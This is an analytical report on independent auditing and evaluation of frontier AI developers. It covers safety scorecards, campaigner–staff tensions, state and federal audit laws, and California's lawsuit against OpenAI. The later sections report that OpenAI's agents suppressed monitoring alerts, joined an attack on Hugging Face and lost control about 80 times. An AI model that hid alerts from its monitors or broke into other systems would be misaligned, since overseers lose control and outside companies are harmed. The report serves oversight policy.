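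Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company with the best practices in that area would score 75 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the median company.

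Anthropic scored 75 per cent for describing a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Safety staff at a company that scored zero can cite Anthropic's example when they ask their managers for the same disclosure. Campaigners can make the same demand in public without confidential information.

The scores measure what companies write, which can differ greatly from what they do. A company could gain marks by promising an internal audit and never carrying it out. An honest company that won't promise what it can't deliver may score worse. An embedded evaluator can help by checking whether the company keeps the commitments that earned it the highest marks.

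Scorecards may still discourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for such language. They also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation. A scorecard that keeps old versions of the commitments would make a quiet change like Google's in 2025 easier to notice.

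Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. They did not test whether AI developers do. A study could test this by giving half of the companies their ratings privately six months before publication and checking whether they improved their frameworks more than the others did, though 12 companies would be too few for a precise answer.

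### Why safety staff and campaigners distrust each other

Some campaigners think safety staff do harm by making dangerous companies look responsible. Amodei's account of recruitment gives this view some support. If thousands of people apply to Anthropic partly because of its safety practices, those practices also help it build more powerful models. Safety staff can answer that the company would build the models anyway, with worse safeguards. The disagreement depends largely on what would happen if safety staff left, which nobody can observe.

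The same disagreement appeared over *Pacing the Frontier*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He objected that a reader could take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean security breaches, while a signatory might mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because he thought a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. Both could be right, since a group like MIRI does not need signatures from AI company employees and can therefore state the danger more plainly.

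Safety staff worry that criticizing their employer in public will hurt them at work. Before OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI says it did not fire him for speaking out, but colleagues who remember the post may still decide to write less.

Outsiders can also make speaking out more unpleasant. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's estimate with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport). The title treats an honest warning as a threat, and an employee who expects that response has a reason to keep her estimate private. It is reasonable to be angry at a company whose own staff think its work might kill everyone, but campaigners can direct that anger at executives' decisions and thank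 employees who give them the facts.

Agreeing on what each side expects would also help. A campaigner could promise a safety researcher not to name her or claim her support, and to correct factual mistakes quickly. In return, the researcher could promise not to expect the campaigner to stay silent about her employer just because they get on well.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Watchdogs also disagree about whether to concentrate on harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, or on future catastrophes. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors criticised it for focusing on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing to people.

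One of their fears was that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was greater to begin with.

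This is good evidence against one simple version of the fear, but it measures what people thought soon after reading a few headlines. The two groups may still compete for legislators' limited time and foundations' limited money.

Groups that disagree about which danger is worse can still work together when a demand serves both. In the restructuring campaign, community groups cared about a charity's money and former employees cared about the safety of advanced AI, but both wanted the nonprofit to keep control. Access to training data could be another shared demand, since it would help both researchers who study racial bias and those who look for deception.

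### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Some groups go further than writing letters. Members of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them. A moderate watchdog might fear that such protests will discredit it too, but they might also make it seem more reasonable to a company by comparison. Researchers call both kinds of influence radical flank effects.

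Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change (*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, 2022). In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. For some participants the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and for some it had a radical agenda.

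People supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics. They saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. The other group having a radical agenda did not have this effect. If the result applies to AI, a group that blocks doors may help moderate watchdogs more than one that only makes extreme demands.

A similar effect may have occurred outside the laboratory in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests and reported the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.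 This was not an experiment, so something else could have caused both changes.

Radical tactics can still hurt the groups that use them. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported movements less when their protests were more extreme. A moderate group may therefore gain while the radical group, or the movement as a whole, becomes less popular.

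These studies all measured public opinion, and none tested whether a chief executive becomes more willing to accept outside evaluators after protesters block the office. The effect on employees could be different, because a company that feels under attack may tighten security and treat any contact with outsiders as suspicious. A safety researcher who meets a moderate campaigner might then have to explain herself to someone who thinks all campaigners are the same. Moderate groups that work with staff should say publicly which tactics they reject before a protest turns violent, because afterwards every group will have to do so.

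## Giving outside review the force of law

Anthropic or OpenAI could cancel its embedded evaluations next year, and the evaluators could do little except complain. A law can add four things that a voluntary agreement can't guarantee:

- a right of access, so that a company breaks the law if it refuses to open its records
- someone other than the company to appoint the evaluator
- a duty to answer findings, by fixing the problem or explaining in writing why not
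- penalties for a company that ignores its duties.

No American law provides all four. The table compares seven measures as of mid-November 2026, except for the federal bill, whose status is as of September.

| Measure | Status | Outside review of developers | Who chooses the reviewer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published in 2025; companies choose whether to sign | External evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | None in the Code; fines under the EU's AI Act |
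| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; state criteria due by 2028 | Optional | The developer; the state designates qualified organisations | None for going without |
| California AB 1405 | Signed the same day; registry due by 2029 | Not required; the law regulates auditors | The developer, from registered auditors | An auditor can lose its registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
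| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No audit required | The developer, if it wants a review | The attorney general can sue |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Annual audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | The developer for the audit; verifiers need a federal licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The developer | None |

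The EU comes closest to a full set of rules for outside review. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

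The AI Act itself goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92), and fine a company that refuses them access (Article 101). But the Commission has to decide to use these powers, and it has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. The duty covers companies that train the most computationally expensive models and earn more than $500 million a year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

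- The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may make it read them on site and restrict note-taking.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor reports any material breaches, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements.
- Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

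The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the Act and its own safety framework, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous. A developer that monitors a tenth of its agents might pass if it promised to monitor "an appropriate share" of them, but would fail if it promised to monitor them all. Because auditors will have to check these commitments from 2028, campaigners have another reason to push for precise ones.

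The Act makes breaking the framework a violation, so an auditor who finds a breach gives the attorney general a basis for a case. It does not require the company to carry out the auditor's recommendations, or even reply to them. In the earlier model, the audit raises p, the chance that outsiders learn of a problem, but has less effect on L, the company's loss. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The fine alone gives the company little reason to make a $20 million repair, so its incentive depends largely on how customers and investors react to the published report.

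State officials may not see much more than the public does. They can ask for the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security information. The Act already exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators could require companies to provide them without exposing them to competitors.

Watchdogs have even less power under the Act. They can report a serious incident to the state, but they can't sue a company that skips its audit. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a public interest group needed a right to sue in case the regulator failed to act, but Illinois lets only the attorney general decide whether to sue.

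### California's rules for auditors

California instead regulated the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028 and develop procedures for removing those with conflicts of interest or poor security. Developers don't have to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

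Developers might still want a review because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version, described in the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption removed a strong reason to get a model reviewed, but it also removed a strong reason to look for the most lenient reviewer, which was probably the bigger danger.

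AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out any audit the law covers, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version, also in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, whichever came first. The new wording would apparently allow an auditor to open job talks with the company the day after finishing the audit.

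California is stricter than Illinois about other conflicts of interest. California auditors must refuse work if a business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Illinois bars a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, so a court might decide that it covers shares but not joint sales. Accenture's business group with Anthropic would therefore be harder to defend in California.

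The registry may not cover embedded evaluators. SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day, defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, METR could test a model for deception without registering, because no state law requires the test.

New York's law probably requires no independent audit, though sources conflict. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that it required one audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York requires no independent audit, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that the audits advocates wanted did not survive in the California or New York law. These last two sources are by specialists who compared the three states'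 laws directly.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment of whether their safeguards are good enough. Only an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department could make that assessment.

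The most original idea in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its rule for taking licences away. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore protect themselves by recording the problems they find. Most evaluators today have the opposite incentive, because they may lose access if they write a critical report.

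The standard is vague. Under it, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would have to judge how much good the model will do as well as how much harm. A developer could answer a worrying test result by predicting larger medical benefits.

The penalties are more serious than those in Illinois. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which could exceed the repair's $20 million cost after three weeks. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would help because officials may have only days to respond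 once they can call a danger imminent.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the independent reviews but has not endorsed the whole bill. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the first federal audits would be due by December 2027, a month before those in Illinois. If Congress overrode the state laws but delayed its own audits, developers could avoid both.

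The White House Accord has no legal means of enforcement. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and its commitments cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord gives safety staff at those companies a promise to quote when managers resist outside review. But a company could keep the promise by hiring a friendly auditor for a week, and nobody could force it to do more.

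### When companies keep voluntary commitments

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what makes companies keep this kind of promise in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. They asked which of these facilities then complied better with the law.

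Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The findings are not encouraging for the Accord. No regulator regularly inspects AI developers, and OpenAI signed two months after its agents broke into another company, when it had strong reasons to promise something. Close surveillance of the whole industry would probably do more than another pledge, and it would also help a developer that wants to be careful, since its rivals would face the same inspections.

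Short and Toffel did not assign commitments at random, so the facilities that kept their commitments may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. Air pollution is also easier to measure than deception in a model. The study is better evidence that surveillance matters than that any particular AI law will work.

### Boeing's representatives of the regulator

A legislature could also give legal duties to people who already work inside the company. Under American aviation law, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf when they check whether an aircraft design meets its rules. Boeing pays these employees, and they know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, the same advantage Braithwaite saw in internal inspectors.

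The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined this system after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes an internal Boeing survey from November 2016 in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found cases in which representatives raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA.

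Boeing had the survey results almost two years before the first crash, and the committee got them from a whistleblower. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes, and the respondents may not have been typical. But employees who held a regulator's authority still worked under managers who controlled their pay and careers.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each representative and bars managers from interfering with their work. An AI law that gave safety staff similar duties should include both protections from the start. It should also let staff contact the regulator without telling their managers.

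The Illinois auditors could use Boeing's survey as a model. They have to assess each developer's internal controls, so they could ask safety staff whether they feel undue pressure and whether they would be afraid to report it. If 39 per cent said they felt undue pressure, the board would know that a signed safety approval might mean very little. But the Illinois whistleblower rules do not list auditors among the people staff may safely tell, so the survey would have to be truly anonymous.

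### Objections to compulsory audits

Compulsory audits can turn into paperwork. A developer might hire someone every year to confirm that the right people signed the right forms, without anyone checking whether the safety tests were any good. The compulsory pollution audits in Gujarat show that this fear is realistic, but they are also the best evidence that the problem can be reduced. Auditors there became far more truthful once the researchers changed their terms of work and had others repeat some measurements. An Illinois official could likewise pick a few claims from each audit and send a second team to check them against the company's logs.

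That works only if reliable logs exist. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December can't easily tell whether staff took a bad test result seriously in March. Developers should have to record each release decision on the day they make it, along with the evidence and any staff objections. This record would protect a safety researcher whose manager later claimed nobody had objected.

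A law may also lock in immature methods. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, then a draft, premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. According to an automated summary of the hearing by Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative warned that a registry would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The objection has some force. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but evaluators have not agreed on how to test a model that may detect that it is being tested.

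Fathom replies that the law should set the goal and let competing verifiers improve their methods. The government would then take licences from those whose work failed in practice. Fathom helped develop this approach, so it is not neutral, but the idea is better than writing today's tests into a statute. However, waiting for failures works poorly when disasters are rare. If a careless verifier approves an AI model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. The regulator would need to repeat verifiers' tests and revoke licences when it finds bad work, rather than wait for a catastrophe.

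Waiting for perfect standards also has a drawback, since auditors may learn faster once they have paying clients and a deadline. Illinois passed its law about 18 months before the first audits. The first reports will probably be uneven, but readers will be able to compare them because the Act requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

The third problem is that companies will pick auditors they like, and every American measure in the table leaves some room for this. Licences and registries can exclude incompetent auditors, but a company can still hire the most lenient one on the list. The state could assign auditors from the list instead. Illinois already charges large developers to cover the cost of administering its Act, so legislators could use a similar charge to pay auditors from a common fund.

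### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI without relying on an audit law. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. The unfair competition accusation could give voluntary promises some legal force. If the state wins, a developer that publicly claims to have independent auditors but restricts what they see may have to defend that claim in court.

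The penalties California seeks in its lawsuit against OpenAI may be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control over agents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The greater threats to OpenAI are orders to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

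Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites the company's October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also told the state about the 80 or so incidents. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the state can easily use these.

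Outside findings are harder to use as evidence. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which matches the count that METR and Redwood Research published in August. But a court may treat their report as hearsay if nobody testifies to it. The state could call the investigators as witnesses or demand the logs they read. Even if the report never becomes evidence, the state's lawyers learned from it which logs to ask for.

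Insiders may matter most in showing what OpenAI knew in advance. Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reports written after July can describe the attack in detail, but testimony from the employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring could more easily prove what those executives expected in May. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026), a weak source, says the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. The dismissed researchers might be able to testify about that, although OpenAI would challenge their motives.

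No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also cites the independent reports it published as a sign of its openness, so both sides may rely on the same documents.

### Will companies share less with evaluators?

OpenAI invited outsiders in and published what went wrong, and some of that material has now appeared in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer at another developer might therefore advise her company to narrow its next evaluation, keep incident reports short, or route investigations through the legal department. Routing investigations through the legal department would be especially damaging because Anthropic already withholds legally privileged information from METR. A developer that made more of its safety records privileged could reduce evaluators' access without changing its agreement with them.

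There is little evidence yet that this is happening. California subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and OpenAI still announced its four embedded assessments on 16 November, the day the state sued. The assessors got less access than METR has at Anthropic, but OpenAI had set out a narrower approach in September, before the subpoena. The next round of agreements will be more informative. If OpenAI excludes incidents that its current terms would cover, or labels many more documents privileged, the lawsuit will be a likely reason.

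Secrecy may not protect a company from lawsuits. Days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026), which cites MediaPost. Anthropic was sued even though it had given evaluators far more access than most developers had.

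States can weaken the incentive to hide problems by reducing penalties when a company discovers a problem, promptly tells an evaluator and the authorities, and repairs it. The programme that Short and Toffel studied worked roughly this way. The reduction should not cover harm to other people, because a developer could then let its agents break into companies and avoid any penalty by confessing. A company should also lose the reduction if it knew about the problem for months or punished the employee who found it.

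Evaluators should prepare for subpoenas too. An agreement can require the evaluator to tell the company about any demand for the evaluator's notes, but it can't guarantee that a court will never see them. Employees need to know this before they are interviewed. An evaluator can protect them by storing names separately from notes, so that a court order for the notes does not automatically reveal who spoke.
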